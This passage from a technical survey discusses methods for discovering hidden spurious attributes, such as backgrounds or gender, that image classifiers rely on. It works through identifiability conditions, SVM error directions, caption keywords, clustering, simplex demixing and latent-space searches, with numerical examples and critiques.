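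The derivation also doesn't specify what the attribute is. Its equations are the same whether the two groups differ in background, lighting or the camera that took the pictures.

The data don't determine the exact proportions either. In *Analysis of Diagnostics (Part II)*, Patrone, Binder and colleagues (2024) study the same problem with blood tests, where two populations have different but unknown infection rates. They count four unknowns, two distributions and two proportions, and the two observed mixtures cannot determine all of them. Suppose the averages of the mistakes and the correct predictions are 1.44 units apart. The groups could be 2 units apart with *m* − *k* = 0.72, or 3 units apart with *m* − *k* = 0.48. Since *m* − *k* cannot exceed 1, the groups are at least 1.44 units apart, but the exact distance is unknown.

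Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, work out when the proportions are identifiable after all. They give two conditions:

- **Limited contamination.** The share of aligned examples among the mistakes and the share of conflicting examples among the correct predictions must add up to less than 1. This is the same as requiring *m* to be larger than *k*. It holds even in the example where 70% of the mistakes are aligned, because only 3% of the correct predictions are conflicting.
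- **Mutual irreducibility.** It must be impossible to describe either population as a mixture that contains some of the other one.

Two bell curves with different averages satisfy the second condition only if they have the same spread. If the averages are 2 units apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, up to about 26% of the wider population could be mistaken for members of the narrower one. So if pictures with water vary more than pictures with forest, the estimated proportions could be considerably wrong. The direction would be unaffected, because all the solutions that fit the two mixtures place the groups' averages on the same line.

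When the second condition holds, we can calculate the proportions from the lowest and highest error probabilities in the class. Menon and colleagues assume that some examples certainly belong to one population and others certainly to the other, so the lowest probability is *e*₀ and the highest is *e*₁. If these are 5% and 40%, and the classifier gets 6.75% of the whole class wrong, the share of conflicting examples is (0.0675 − 0.05)/(0.40 − 0.05), or 5%. Menon and colleagues warn that ordinary logistic regression can give probabilities close to 1 whatever the true maximum is, so one needs a more flexible model. They also suggest using the 1% and 99% quantiles instead of the lowest and highest values, because outliers distort those values.

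The unknown proportions matter most when dividing a class into groups, because the right cut-off depends on them. One cut-off can be found without knowing them. Patrone and colleagues show that one mixture is denser than the other exactly where one pure population is denser than the other. In an audit set, this is where the error probability exceeds the error rate of the whole class, 6.75% in the example. This cut-off is the best one when the groups are equal in size, but when only 5% of the examples are conflicting, it puts many aligned examples in the conflicting group. Selecting only the examples that are more likely to be conflicting than aligned requires a cut-off at the midpoint between *e*₀ and *e*₁, which is 22.5% here.

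If *e*₀ = *e*₁, then *m* = *k*, and nothing about the attribute is identifiable.

One classifier's correct and incorrect marks can never refute the uniformity condition. Blanchard and colleagues note that treating the two observed mixtures as the pure populations is always a valid solution. The "attribute" would then be whatever distinguishes the mistakes from the correct predictions, with *e*₀ = 0 and *e*₁ = 1. If the classifier failed on blurred pictures, the same calculation would return a direction for blur. Any argument that the hidden attribute is the background therefore has to rest on something other than these marks.

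### What the embedding must leave out

If *x* is the full picture, P(error | *x*, *y*) must be 0 or 1, because a fixed classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture. But if the background is plainly visible, the formula for this probability gives *e*₀ or *e*₁, for instance 5% or 40%. These values agree only if the classifier gets every aligned example right and every conflicting example wrong.

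The uniformity condition can therefore hold only for a description of the picture that omits whatever else decides the errors. If we replace *x* with an embedding *z* that many different pictures could share, P(error | *z*, *y*) is the fraction of those pictures that the classifier gets wrong. For example, if the embedding records only the background, the classifier might misclassify 40% of the waterbirds shown against a given forest, with the errors depending on how easy each bird is to recognise.

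The embedding in the classifier's last layer contains everything the classifier uses to decide, because a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers determines the answer. Among the waterbirds, the flat boundary between mistakes and correct predictions is therefore the classifier's own decision boundary. Fitting that boundary perfectly would recover the last layer's weights, which were already known and which combine the bird with the background.

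An embedding from another network, such as CLIP, leaves out some of what causes the classifier's errors, but it probably still records whether the bird is small, blurred or half hidden by reeds. If such pictures are harder for the classifier, the pictures it gets wrong will also differ in these respects from the ones it gets right, and the uniformity condition fails.

The condition holds in one general situation, when the embedding is statistically independent, within each group, of everything else that determines whether the classifier is right. Once the group is known, the embedding then gives no further information about the chance of an error. An embedding of the background with the bird cut out might come close on Waterbirds, where the researchers pasted the birds onto the backgrounds. But cutting out the bird assumes that the hidden attribute is in the background, which is what the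 comparison was supposed to find out.

### The same argument for biased pseudo-labels

Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, use this kind of independence for a different purpose. They want a classifier to exploit a spurious attribute in a new setting where the attribute's relationship to the class has changed and no class labels are available. In one of their examples, a dataset of coloured digits, shape predicts the class correctly 75% of the time. Colour can predict it better, but which colour goes with which class varies between settings.

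They first train a predictor that uses only the stable features, such as shape. In the new setting, its guesses serve as *pseudo-labels*, which stand in for the missing class labels. A second predictor then learns to predict the pseudo-labels from the unstable features, such as colour. Since the pseudo-labels are often wrong, its probabilities are biased and need a correction. Let *Y* be the true class, coded as 0 or 1, and *Ŷ* the pseudo-label. Let ε₀ and ε₁ be the probabilities that the pseudo-label is right for the two classes. The corrected probability is

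P(*Y* = 1 | colour) = [P(*Ŷ* = 1 | colour) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

If the pseudo-labels are right 75% of the time in both classes, and 70% of the red digits have the pseudo-label 1, the probability that a red digit really belongs to class 1 is (0.70 + 0.75 − 1)/0.5, or 90%. The second predictor can therefore be more accurate than the labels it learned from.

The formula requires the stable and unstable features to be independent within each class. Because the pseudo-label depends only on the stable features, its error rate within each class is then the same for every colour. The stable features must also be informative about the class, which is equivalent to ε₀ + ε₁ being greater than 1. Finally, the first predictor must be calibrated, meaning its probabilities match the actual frequencies, because Eastwood and colleagues estimate ε₀ and ε₁ from those probabilities.

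They tested the method on artificial data in which the unstable feature agreed with the class in 95% and 70% of cases in the two training settings, but in only 10% in the test setting. Ordinary training gave 9.9% accuracy, and the stable feature alone gave about 75%. With the correction, accuracy reached 89.2%, close to the maximum of 90%. In a second artificial dataset, the stable feature directly influenced the unstable one. This violated the independence requirement, but accuracy was still 88.6%. The researchers suggest that the violation may have been weak in the test setting, or that a weaker requirement may be enough.

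Replacing the true class with *b* and the pseudo-label with the mark "incorrect" turns their formula into

P(*b* = 1 | *z*, *y*) = [P(error | *z*, *y*) − *e*₀] / (*e*₁ − *e*₀),

which is the formula from the beginning of this section solved for the attribute. The important difference is in how one gets the constants. Eastwood and colleagues have a calibrated predictor of the class, but someone who doesn't know the hidden attribute has no calibrated predictor of it. Without further assumptions, the errors therefore give a ranking of the examples and no actual probabilities.

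### What the independence condition adds

So far, the direction is the displacement between two groups of pictures. Whether this is also the direction of the attribute is a separate matter. Suppose that changing the background from water to land adds a fixed vector **v** to the embedding, and write **r** for everything else in the embedding. The displacement is then

μ₁ − μ₀ = **v** + (average of **r** on land − average of **r** on water).

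Under the independence condition, the other features have the same distribution on both backgrounds, so the bracket is zero and only **v** remains. When this condition fails, the displacement also contains every feature that tends to accompany the attribute. For example, in ordinary photographs, a duck on land is usually standing with its legs visible, while a duck on water is usually swimming, so the displacement would contain legs as well as land. Waterbirds is a favourable case because its backgrounds are artificial. CelebA is less favourable because blond men and blond women also tend to differ in features such as hair length.

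A failure of independence doesn't come from the classifier's mistakes. Someone with a correct background label for every picture would compute the same displacement, which would still include the legs. The legs may even help to sort the pictures into the two groups, but they would mislead anyone who moved an embedding along the displacement to find out how the classifier responds to the background alone.

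### An example with two coordinates

Suppose the embedding has two coordinates. The first measures the background and averages +1 for bias-conflicting examples and −1 for bias-aligned ones. The second measures something else. For the classifier that follows the background in 98% of cases, 72% of the mistakes and 0.1% of the correct predictions are conflicting. If both conditions hold, the average embeddings of the mistakes and the correct predictions differ by (0.72 − 0.001) · 2, or about 1.44, along the first coordinate and not at all along the second, so the difference points exactly in the direction of the bias.

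Now suppose the second coordinate measures how easy the bird is to see, which is unrelated to the background, and the mistakes average 1 unit lower on it than the correct predictions. This violates the uniformity condition. The difference between the averages becomes (1.44, −1), which is about 35 degrees from the background's direction.

Alternatively, suppose the uniformity condition holds, but the conflicting examples also differ from the aligned ones on the second coordinate, by half as much as on the first. This violates the independence condition. The displacement is now (2, 1), and the averages of the mistakes and the correct predictions differ by (1.44, 0.72). The comparison recovers the displacement's direction exactly, but that direction is tilted about 27 degrees from the first coordinate axis.

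More data would not fix either problem. A larger audit set reduces the random error in the averages, so the estimate converges to the tilted direction.

The two tilts respond differently to the classifier and the audit set. The following table keeps the gap in difficulty at 1 unit and changes only the proportions:

| Error rates (aligned, conflicting) | Conflicting share of the class | Among mistakes | Among correct predictions | Difference along the background | Tilt from difficulty |
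|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 98% | 5% | 72% | 0.1% | 1.44 | 35° |
| 5%, 40% | 5% | 30% | 3% | 0.53 | 62° |
| 5%, 40% | 50% | 89% | 39% | 1.00 | 45° |

With the more realistic error rates in the second row, the estimated direction reflects difficulty more than the background. A balanced audit set reduces the tilt but does not remove it. The tilt from the failure of independence would be 27 degrees in all three rows, because changing the proportions changes the length of the displacement but not its direction.

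This suggests a partial check on the uniformity condition. Two classifiers that rely on the same attribute should give parallel directions on the same audit set in the same embedding. If the directions differ by more than sampling error can explain, at least one classifier violates the condition. Parallel directions are weaker evidence that it holds, since both classifiers may make more mistakes on the same half-hidden birds. The check also can't detect a failure of independence, which would tilt both directions equally.

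## Fitting a boundary between correct and incorrect examples

One can compare a classifier's mistakes with its correct predictions by subtracting their averages, or by training a second classifier to tell them apart. Jain and colleagues train one for each class and use the normal to its boundary as the direction that separates the two groups.

### From the audit set to a direction

They first embed every image in the audit set with CLIP. They then standardise each coordinate, using its mean and standard deviation over the training images, and rescale every embedding to length 1. They label an image *s* = +1 if the audited classifier classified it correctly and *s* = −1 if it did not.

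For each class, they then train a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a flat boundary between two sets of points with as wide a margin as possible. The SVM consists of the vector *v* and the constant *t* that minimise

½‖*v*‖² + *C* · Σ max(0, 1 − *s*ᵢ(*v·z*ᵢ + *t*)),

where *z*ᵢ is the embedding of the *i*th image. The first term is small when the margin is wide. The sum adds a penalty for every image inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, and *C* determines how heavily these penalties count. Jain and colleagues choose *C* by fitting the SVM on one half of the audit set, testing it on the other half, and keeping the value that works best. Mistakes are usually the minority, so each mistake gets more weight, which makes both kinds of example count equally in total. Otherwise an SVM could do well by predicting "correct" every time.

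The vector *v* is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the correct predictions. The value *v·z* + *t* is proportional to an image's signed distance from the boundary, so ranking images by this value puts the most typical mistakes at one end and the most typical correct predictions at the other.

The choice of *C* also affects the direction of *v*. If *C* is very small, every image lies inside the margin, and *v* is proportional to the displacement, which is the average of the correct predictions minus the average of the mistakes. With a larger *C*, only the images near the boundary or on its wrong side contribute, and *v* can point in a quite different direction.

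To describe the direction in words, Jain and colleagues prepare a list of candidate captions and a generic one, such as "a photo of a person". They subtract the generic caption's embedding *r* from each candidate's embedding *c* and apply the SVM to the normalized difference, (*c* − *r*)/‖*c* − *r*‖. The subtraction removes what the captions have in common. The captions with the most negative SVM values describe the failure. For faces, the researchers assembled the list from the attributes that CelebA annotates, such as moustaches and heavy makeup, so the method could only return something on that list.

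### Recovering gender from mistakes about age

Jain and colleagues tested the method on CelebA with age as the class and gender as the hidden attribute. They selected the training images so that old men outnumbered old women by four to one, and young women outnumbered young men by the same ratio. The audit set contained 1,795 images from each of the four groups. The classifier correctly classified 90.4% of old men but only 54.2% of old women, and 91.5% of young women but only 56.8% of young men.

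Old women or young men appeared in 33% of the test images and in 89% of those the SVMs flagged as mistakes. At the accuracies above, they would appear in only about 71% of the classifier's actual mistakes. The SVMs' predictions reveal the attribute more clearly than the mistakes they learned from. This fits the theorem that the best separator of two mixtures also separates the underlying populations. A flat boundary can reproduce the regular mistakes on old women but not the scattered ones on old men.

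Ranking the test images with the SVMs also put more old women and young men among the hardest images than ranking them by the classifier's own confidence. A classifier can be unsure about an image for many unrelated reasons, whereas a flat boundary mostly captures patterns that many mistakes share. The SVM ranking also beat the amplified network from *Learning from Failure*, the confidence of a network that stopped training early, and Domino, an earlier method by Eyuboglu and colleagues that searches CLIP embeddings for clusters of mistakes.

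The comparison with confidence had the same result under less favourable conditions. One audit set had the same four-to-one imbalance as the training data, with 810 images in each rare group. Another test used unaltered CelebA data, in which women made up 39.5% of the old faces and 55.0% of the mistakes on them.

The choice of embedding mattered more. Features from another network trained on ImageNet worked only slightly worse than CLIP. But when the researchers used the audited classifier's own last-layer embedding, the SVM ranking was close to the ranking by confidence, as expected if the SVM's boundary in that embedding is the classifier's own decision boundary. This SVM also predicted that the classifier would get every training image right, which made it useless for finding rare training images to emphasise.

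### Measuring the strength of the bias

An SVM's accuracy at predicting a classifier's mistakes on held-out images can measure the classifier's bias. Jain and colleagues score this by averaging the SVM's accuracy on the mistakes and its accuracy on the correct predictions. When they varied the gender ratio in the training data from 1:1 to 8:1, the score correlated strongly with the imbalance.

The score does not measure how accurate the direction is, though. In the balanced audit set, women would make up about 83% of the mistakes on old faces and 37% of the correct predictions. An SVM that relied only on gender, and recognised it perfectly, would correctly classify about 83% of the mistakes and 63% of the correct predictions, so its score would be only 73%. A much higher score would mean that the SVM was also using something other than gender.

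### What retraining gained

The researchers then doubled the weight of every training image that the SVMs flagged and trained the classifier again:

| Training | Young men | Old women | Young women | Old men | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.8% | 54.2% | 91.5% | 90.4% | 79.5% |
| Double weight for flagged images | 59.0% | 56.8% | 90.3% | 90.1% | 79.6% |
| Double weight by true group labels | 60.0% | 56.9% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 79.7% |

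Using the flagged images helped the two weak groups nearly as much as using the true labels. But doubling the weights hardly helped with either, and the gap between men and women in each age class stayed above 29 percentage points, so the limiting factor here was the reweighting rather than the direction.

Collecting new images helped more in a test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 20 broad classes of five kinds each. The researchers removed 75% of the training images of one kind in each class, such as beavers among the aquatic mammals. The caption naming the depleted kind ranked first as a description of the mistakes in 80% of the classes, and in the top two in 95%. When they added 100 images per class from a reserve, overall accuracy rose from 69.6% to 72.0% if they chose the images by SVM value, to 71.6% by low confidence, and to 71.2% at random.

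### Datasets without a planted bias

On CIFAR-10, another set of small photographs, the method described the difficult cats as white cats on grass. Jain and colleagues checked this with an image generator that works from CLIP embeddings. When they rotated the embedding of "a photo of a cat" towards the difficult end of the direction, the generator produced white cats on grass. Across the ten classes, the classifier was less accurate on images made this way than on images from the generic captions.

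They also generated 100 images per class from the captions for the difficult cases and used them to retrain the last layer. Accuracy improved on real images that matched those captions, but overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8%.

The evidence from chest X-rays is harder to interpret. One classifier detected effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Among patients without effusion, 38% of the X-rays were anterior-posterior images, in which the beam enters from the front. The share rose to 55% among the classifier's mistakes and 60% among the images that the SVM flagged. X-rays in which the beam enters from behind require a patient who is well enough to stand, so the classifier may have used the position as a sign of illness. But anterior-posterior images are also usually less clear, and this alone may be why the classifier misclassified them more often.

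A further experiment confirms that the SVM also responds to difficulty. The researchers added noise to 10% of the ImageNet training images and half of the test images, regardless of class. The images that the SVMs ranked as hardest included more noisy ones than the images with the lowest confidence. The uniformity condition from the previous section fails here, and a better-fitting boundary would not correct this.

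### Naming the attribute from captions

A prepared list of captions limits the search to attributes someone has already thought of. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) avoids the list with a method called Bias-to-Text. A captioning model describes every misclassified image in a class, and a keyword extractor picks out common terms from the descriptions.

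Many of these keywords are uninformative. Nearly every caption of a waterbird mentions a bird, for example. To filter them, Kim and colleagues use CLIP to calculate the average cosine similarity between a keyword and the misclassified images, and subtract the average similarity between the keyword and the correctly classified images. Since they scale all embeddings to length 1, a cosine is a dot product, and the score of a keyword with embedding *k*ₑ equals

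*k*ₑ · (average of mistakes − average of correct predictions).

Bias-to-Text's score measures how well a word aligns with the displacement between mistakes and correct predictions, although the method never computes this direction explicitly. It therefore has the same weakness, and "blurry" could score highly simply because blurred pictures are harder to classify.

For waterbirds, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "forest" 2.27, while "bird" scored −0.09. For blond people in CelebA, "man" scored 1.06. The top keyword for landbirds was "seagull", at 3.10. Gulls count as waterbirds in this dataset, so the captioning model had apparently mislabeled landbirds over water as gulls. The captioning model shared the classifier's bias, which helped to expose that bias but also gave it a misleading name.

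Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the classifier's accuracy on images that match the keyword. This is weaker support than it seems, because a strong negative correlation was almost inevitable when both quantities compare how similar the keyword is to the same correctly and incorrectly classified images.

Retraining gives better evidence. The researchers used the keywords as group names and used CLIP to assign every training image to the closest one. They then minimised the loss in the worst group, as Sagawa and colleagues do with true group labels. Worst-group accuracy was 90.7% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA. The true labels gave 89.9% and 90.0%, and ordinary training gave 62.6% and 47.7%. The classifier's mistakes were needed only to find the keywords, because CLIP can recognise forests and lakes directly once someone knows that the background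 matters.

On ImageNet, the keyword for ants that a classifier mistook for bees was "flower", a hidden attribute that nobody had deliberately added to the data. A keyword can also reveal wrong labels instead of a hidden attribute. Images labelled "fly" had the keyword "bee" because they did show bees.

The method's results depend on the captioning model. Five models all produced "man", "forest" and "beach", but only one of them produced "rainforest". Kim and colleagues warn that captions may be uninformative for medical and satellite images, since a model trained on pictures from the web has seen few like them.

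### Why one boundary merges different failures

A flat boundary has only one normal, so it gives a single direction even when the classifier fails on two different groups. Suppose waterbirds usually appear on water but sometimes in a forest or in snow. Relative to water, a forest shifts the embedding by (1, 0) and snow shifts it by (0, 1). If both rare groups are equally large and the classifier fails on them equally often, the average embedding of the mistakes minus that of the correct predictions points along (1, 1). This direction is 45 degrees from each shift and may not correspond to any recognisable background.

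Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers*, found such a case among the aquatic mammals of CIFAR-100. Their classifier correctly classified 54.6% of them overall, but only 34% of the beavers and 37% of the whales. When they applied Jain and colleagues' method, one end of the direction matched dolphins and otters, on which the classifier did well. The other end, which should have represented the failures, matched neither beavers nor whales, which have little in common apart from the classifier's difficulty with them.

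### Finding several directions

To separate such failures, Zhang and colleagues use more information about each prediction than whether it was correct. For every image they record a vector *u* that contains the correctness mark, the classifier's loss, and the scores it gave to the classes. They then apply partial least squares, a statistical method for finding related patterns in two sets of measurements. It chooses a direction *v* for the CLIP embeddings *z* and a direction *h* for the records *u*, both of length 1, so as to maximise the average of

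(*v·z*)(*h·u*).

The result is a direction in the images that varies with some aspect of the classifier's behaviour. The method then subtracts the part of *z* that *v·z* predicts and the part of *u* that *h·u* predicts, and searches what remains for the next pair of directions.

This could not work with the correctness marks alone. If *u* were a single number, centred on its average, the first *v* would be the displacement between the mistakes and the correct predictions. Subtracting the explained part of *u* would leave zero, so there would be no second direction to find. The class scores add the missing information by distinguishing between different mistakes, such as a beaver classified as a small mammal and a whale classified as a fish.

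To find out which directions represent failures, Zhang and colleagues assign each held-out image to the direction on which it scores highest and compute the classifier's accuracy for each of the resulting sets. On CIFAR-100, they looked for the weakest two of the five kinds in each class:

| Method | Weak kinds found | Similarity to the true kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Partial least squares | 57.5% | 22.97 |
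| Principal components | 52.5% | 10.76 |
| Jain and colleagues | 45.0% | 3.06 |
| Domino | 35.0% | 12.20 |

Guessing two of the five kinds at random would find 40% of the weak ones on average. With two weak kinds in each of 20 classes, the results correspond to finding 23 of the 40 with partial least squares and 21 with principal components. Principal components are the directions along which the images vary most, regardless of the classifier's behaviour. Partial least squares, which uses that behaviour to choose the directions, therefore improved detection only slightly, although in both cases the researchers then used the classifier's accuracy to pick out the weak sets.

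The similarity column matches each direction with the CLIP embedding of a caption such as "a photo of a beaver" and adds up the absolute cosines, in percent. This puts single-direction methods at a disadvantage, including Jain and colleagues' SVM, which has only two ends to match with five kinds. When Zhang and colleagues restricted their method to two directions, it still scored 9.9, about three times the SVM's score. But even their full method's score of 22.97 is a total cosine of only about 0.23 across five kinds, so none of these methods found directions close to the caption embeddings.

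Retraining produced modest gains. Ordinary training gave 24.8% accuracy on the weakest kind in each class and 33.6% on the second weakest. Retraining with the groups from partial least squares raised these figures to 27.2% and 38.4%, compared with 26.7% and 34.5% for groups from the SVM. Adding new images helped more, giving 35.6% and 45.1% when partial least squares selected them and 33.7% and 41.9% when the SVM did.

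### Amplifying the correlation and then clustering

Yenamandra and colleagues use clusters instead of directions. Their method, FACTS, first trains a new network to rely on the hidden attribute as heavily as possible, because this moves the bias-conflicting images further from the others. They do this with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that restricts the network to simple rules.

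They choose the strength of the penalty without attribute labels. For each setting, they take the network at its highest training accuracy and measure how much the probability it assigns to the correct class varies among the images of each class. This variance is large when the network gives some images a probability near 1 and others near 0, as it would if it relied on the background alone. They keep the setting with the largest average variance. In a test with a 95% correlation, the resulting network was 23 percentage points more accurate on the bias-aligned training images than on the bias-conflicting ones, compared with a gap of 0.1 points for an ordinary network.

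In the second stage, FACTS fits a mixture model with 36 clusters to the audit images of each class. Each cluster has one bell-shaped distribution over the CLIP embeddings, which keeps its images visually similar, and another over the amplified network's class scores, which separates images with different biases. To fit the model, FACTS alternates between assigning images to clusters and re-estimating the clusters. It then sorts the clusters by accuracy, lowest first, and presents the most typical images of each.

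The main test used NICO++, a collection of ordinary photographs. Yenamandra and colleagues selected six classes and six contexts, such as grass, water and dim lighting, and made each context go with one class in 75%, 90% or 95% of the images. Every class then has five bias-conflicting groups. For each of these groups, they took the best-matching cluster and counted how many of its ten most typical images belonged to the group. The averages were:

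| Dataset | Jain and colleagues | Domino | FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| NICO++, 75% | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| NICO++, 90% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| NICO++, 95% | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

FACTS scored more than twice as high as Domino when each class had five bias-conflicting groups, but had no advantage when each class had one. The SVM's score of 0.19 is almost the best that a single list of mistakes can achieve with five groups. If all ten images at the difficult end of the list are bias-conflicting, their shares in the five groups add up to 1, so the average is 0.2. The SVM therefore found bias-conflicting images almost without error but could not sort them by context.

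The measure also favours methods that produce many clusters, since only the best match for each group counts. A user who doesn't know the groups would have to pick the right clusters out of 36. Sorting the clusters by accuracy makes this easier, and it ranked the bias-conflicting ones near the top, with an average precision of 0.97 (1 is perfect). But on average, the best cluster for a group recovered only 34% of the group's images, compared with 15% for Domino.

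Most of the improvement came from the amplified network's class scores. On NICO++ with a 95% correlation, clustering by CLIP embeddings alone gave 0.38, clustering by class scores alone gave 0.58, and using both gave 0.62. Replacing the class scores with just the predicted class lowered the combined result back to 0.38.

FACTS assumes that each image has at most one spurious attribute. Like *Learning from Failure*, it exposes the biases of a network trained to amplify them rather than those of an existing classifier.

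### How many mixtures it takes to separate several groups

In July 2026, two papers extended the two-mixture theorem to more than two populations. *Simplex Demixing* (De la Fuente and Thaler, 2026) develops a method for particle collisions, where physicists want to distinguish between jets produced by down quarks, up quarks and gluons. *Multiclass Classification without Labels via Posterior Simplex Geometry* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) gives a general proof and tests the result on images.

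Suppose there are *K* populations, and *M* mixtures contain them in different, unknown proportions. Train a classifier to predict which mixture an example came from. Its ideal output for an example *x* is a list *g*(*x*) of *M* probabilities. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues prove that

*g*(*x*) = α₁(*x*)*q*₁ + … + α_K(*x*)*q*_K,

where α_k(*x*) is the probability that *x* belongs to population *k*, and *q*_k lists the probabilities that a member of population *k* comes from each mixture. All the outputs therefore lie in a shape with *K* corners, called a simplex. It is a line segment for two populations, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. An example that certainly belongs to one population lies at a corner, and an ambiguous one lies in between.

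Anyone who finds the corners can work out each example's probability of belonging to each population, as well as the proportions in every mixture. The data still don't reveal which population is which. The proof requires three main conditions:

- **Shared populations.** Each population must look the same in every mixture. For mistakes and correct predictions, this is the uniformity condition.
- **Distinct proportions.** The lists *q*₁, …, *q*_K must be linearly independent, so that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. This is possible only if there are at least as many mixtures as populations.
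- **Unmistakable examples.** Each population must include some examples that could not belong to any other. Without them, no outputs reach the corners.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues tested this on photographs of ten types of galaxy, which they divided into 20 mixtures. Fitting a simplex to the outputs gave 58.4% accuracy without class labels or known proportions. Knowing the proportions raised this to 66.1%, and training with class labels gave 80.2%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, accuracy rose from 55% with ten mixtures to about 65% with 30 or more, so adding mixtures beyond the minimum helped. They built the mixtures by drawing images at random from each class, which guaranteed the first condition, but real mistakes may not meet it.

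For a single class, correct and incorrect predictions are two mixtures, so they can separate at most two populations. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of waterbirds wrong on water, 20% in snow and 40% in a forest. The ideal output is one number, the probability of an error, so the three "corners" lie on one line at 5%, 20% and 40%. A waterbird that is certainly in snow has an error probability of 20%, and so does one with a 57% chance of being on water and a 43% chance of being in a forest. The error probability alone can't distinguish these two cases, however much data there is.

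Sorting the mistakes by predicted class would provide more mixtures. In NICO++, a bird photographed in the context that usually goes with another class will tend to be mistaken for that class. The six possible predictions give six mixtures for the six contexts, which is just enough, provided that within each context the prediction does not depend on anything else in the picture. This wouldn't help in Waterbirds, because every misclassified waterbird is predicted to be a landbird.

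## Searching for an attribute on which the classifier behaves differently

One can also look for a hidden attribute without first separating the classifier's mistakes from its correct predictions. One starts with an arbitrary candidate attribute, measures how much the classifier's behavior changes with it, and adjusts the candidate to maximize that change.

A classifier should treat many pictures differently, for example when they belong to different classes. These methods therefore need a penalty or another restriction to rule out unwanted attributes, and this restriction largely determines which attribute they find.

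### Moving images across a hyperplane

Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, search the latent space of an image generator. A generator turns a list of numbers *z*, called a latent vector, into a picture, and gradual changes to *z* change the picture gradually. Earlier work on editing photographs had found that a flat boundary, or hyperplane, in this space can separate the values of an attribute such as age. Li and Xu therefore represent the hidden attribute as an unknown hyperplane with normal vector *w*. They start with a random hyperplane and repeat four steps:

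1. Draw a random latent vector and move it to the nearest point on the hyperplane, *z*₀.
2. Generate *N* images from *z*₀ + α*w*/‖*w*‖, with evenly spaced values of α. For faces, they use six images, with α from −3 to 3.
3. Run the classifier on each image and record the probability *p*ᵢ that it assigns to the class.
4. Adjust the hyperplane to reduce the loss below. The generator and the classifier stay fixed.

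The loss is

*L*_V = −log [ (1/(*N* − 1)) · Σ |*p*ᵢ₊₁ − *p*ᵢ| ].

The expression in square brackets is the average size of the change in the prediction from one image to the next, which Li and Xu call the total variation. If the probability rises steadily from 0.40 to 0.95 over six images, the average change is 0.55/5, or 0.11. Increases and decreases both count, so a probability that rises and then falls back also gives a high total variation.

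The search can find a bias that never causes a mistake, because the prediction doesn't have to cross 0.5. It also needs no audit set, but it can find only attributes that the generator can vary. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (2024) describes a related method that keeps the generator's existing latent dimensions and ranks them by how steeply the classifier's output changes along each one. The paper demonstrates this method only on synthetic images.

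### Keeping the search away from the class

For a classifier that predicts gender, turning a man into a woman changes the prediction a great deal, so the search could simply return gender. To prevent this, Li and Xu fit a second hyperplane to the class labels, with normal *w*_t, and penalise any overlap with it. The full loss is

*L* = *L*_V + λ*L*_⊥, with *L*_⊥ = *w·w*_t + Σ *w·w*_k.

The vectors *w*_k are the normals for attributes the user already knows about and wants to exclude, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. When two normals are perpendicular, moving an image along one does not change its distance from the other's hyperplane.

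The printed formula has no absolute value signs, so it would reward a vector that points exactly opposite to *w*_t, even though that vector would change the class just as much. The penalty works as intended only if it uses the absolute value of each product.

Li and Xu tested the method on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, and dSprites, a set of simple shapes. Every attribute in these datasets has labels. They trained each classifier on data in which a chosen attribute agreed with the class in 90% of cases and then measured the absolute cosine between the direction they found and the true directions:

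| Dataset | Penalty | Cosine with the hidden attribute | Cosine with the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | No | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| SmallNORB | Yes | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| dSprites | No | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| dSprites | Yes | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Without the penalty, the directions were about as close to the class as to the hidden attribute. The penalty moved them away from the class but no closer to the hidden attribute. Li and Xu compare methods mainly by the difference between a direction's cosine similarity to the hidden attribute and its cosine similarity to the class, and by that measure their method did better than the existing ones they tested. The penalty improved this difference only by reducing the similarity to the class.

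The cosines with the hidden attribute are also no better than chance. These generators have ten-dimensional latent spaces, where a random direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.26 with any fixed direction. Making the classifier more biased hardly helped. When the share of SmallNORB training images that fitted the correlation rose from 75% to 99%, the cosine went from 0.23 to 0.25.

The results for faces are somewhat better. Li and Xu trained gender classifiers on two face datasets and searched with two generators. The four combinations gave cosines of 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.28, while chance level is only about 0.04 because the generators have 512 latent dimensions. However, the true bias of these classifiers was unknown, so Li and Xu used as a reference whichever of age, smile, glasses and pose produced the largest total variation, which is the quantity their own method maximises.

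Ten people also named what changed in the faces generated after those four attributes were added to the penalty. In three of the four combinations, the most common answer was baldness or hair length. In the fourth it was age, which the penalty should have excluded.

### When orthogonality excludes the right attribute

Suppose the latent space has three coordinates, for gender, hair length and lighting, and a gender classifier's score rises by 3, 2 and 1 per unit, respectively. The score then changes fastest along (3, 2, 1), so a search without a penalty returns mostly gender. If the gender hyperplane has the normal (1, 0, 0), a strict penalty leaves (0, 2, 1) as the best direction. The search then correctly returns mostly hair length, which affects the score more than lighting does.

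But hair length helps to predict gender, so the normal of a hyperplane fitted to gender labels will usually tilt towards it. Suppose the normal is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The best direction perpendicular to it is (0.12, −0.16, 1), which is almost pure lighting. The classifier responds twice as strongly to hair length as to lighting, but the search misses hair length because the penalty counts it as part of gender.

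The tilt disappears if hair length and gender are unrelated in the labelled data. Requiring orthogonality therefore amounts to assuming that the attribute and the class are independent. This is awkward when searching for spurious attributes, which by definition correlate with the class in the training data.

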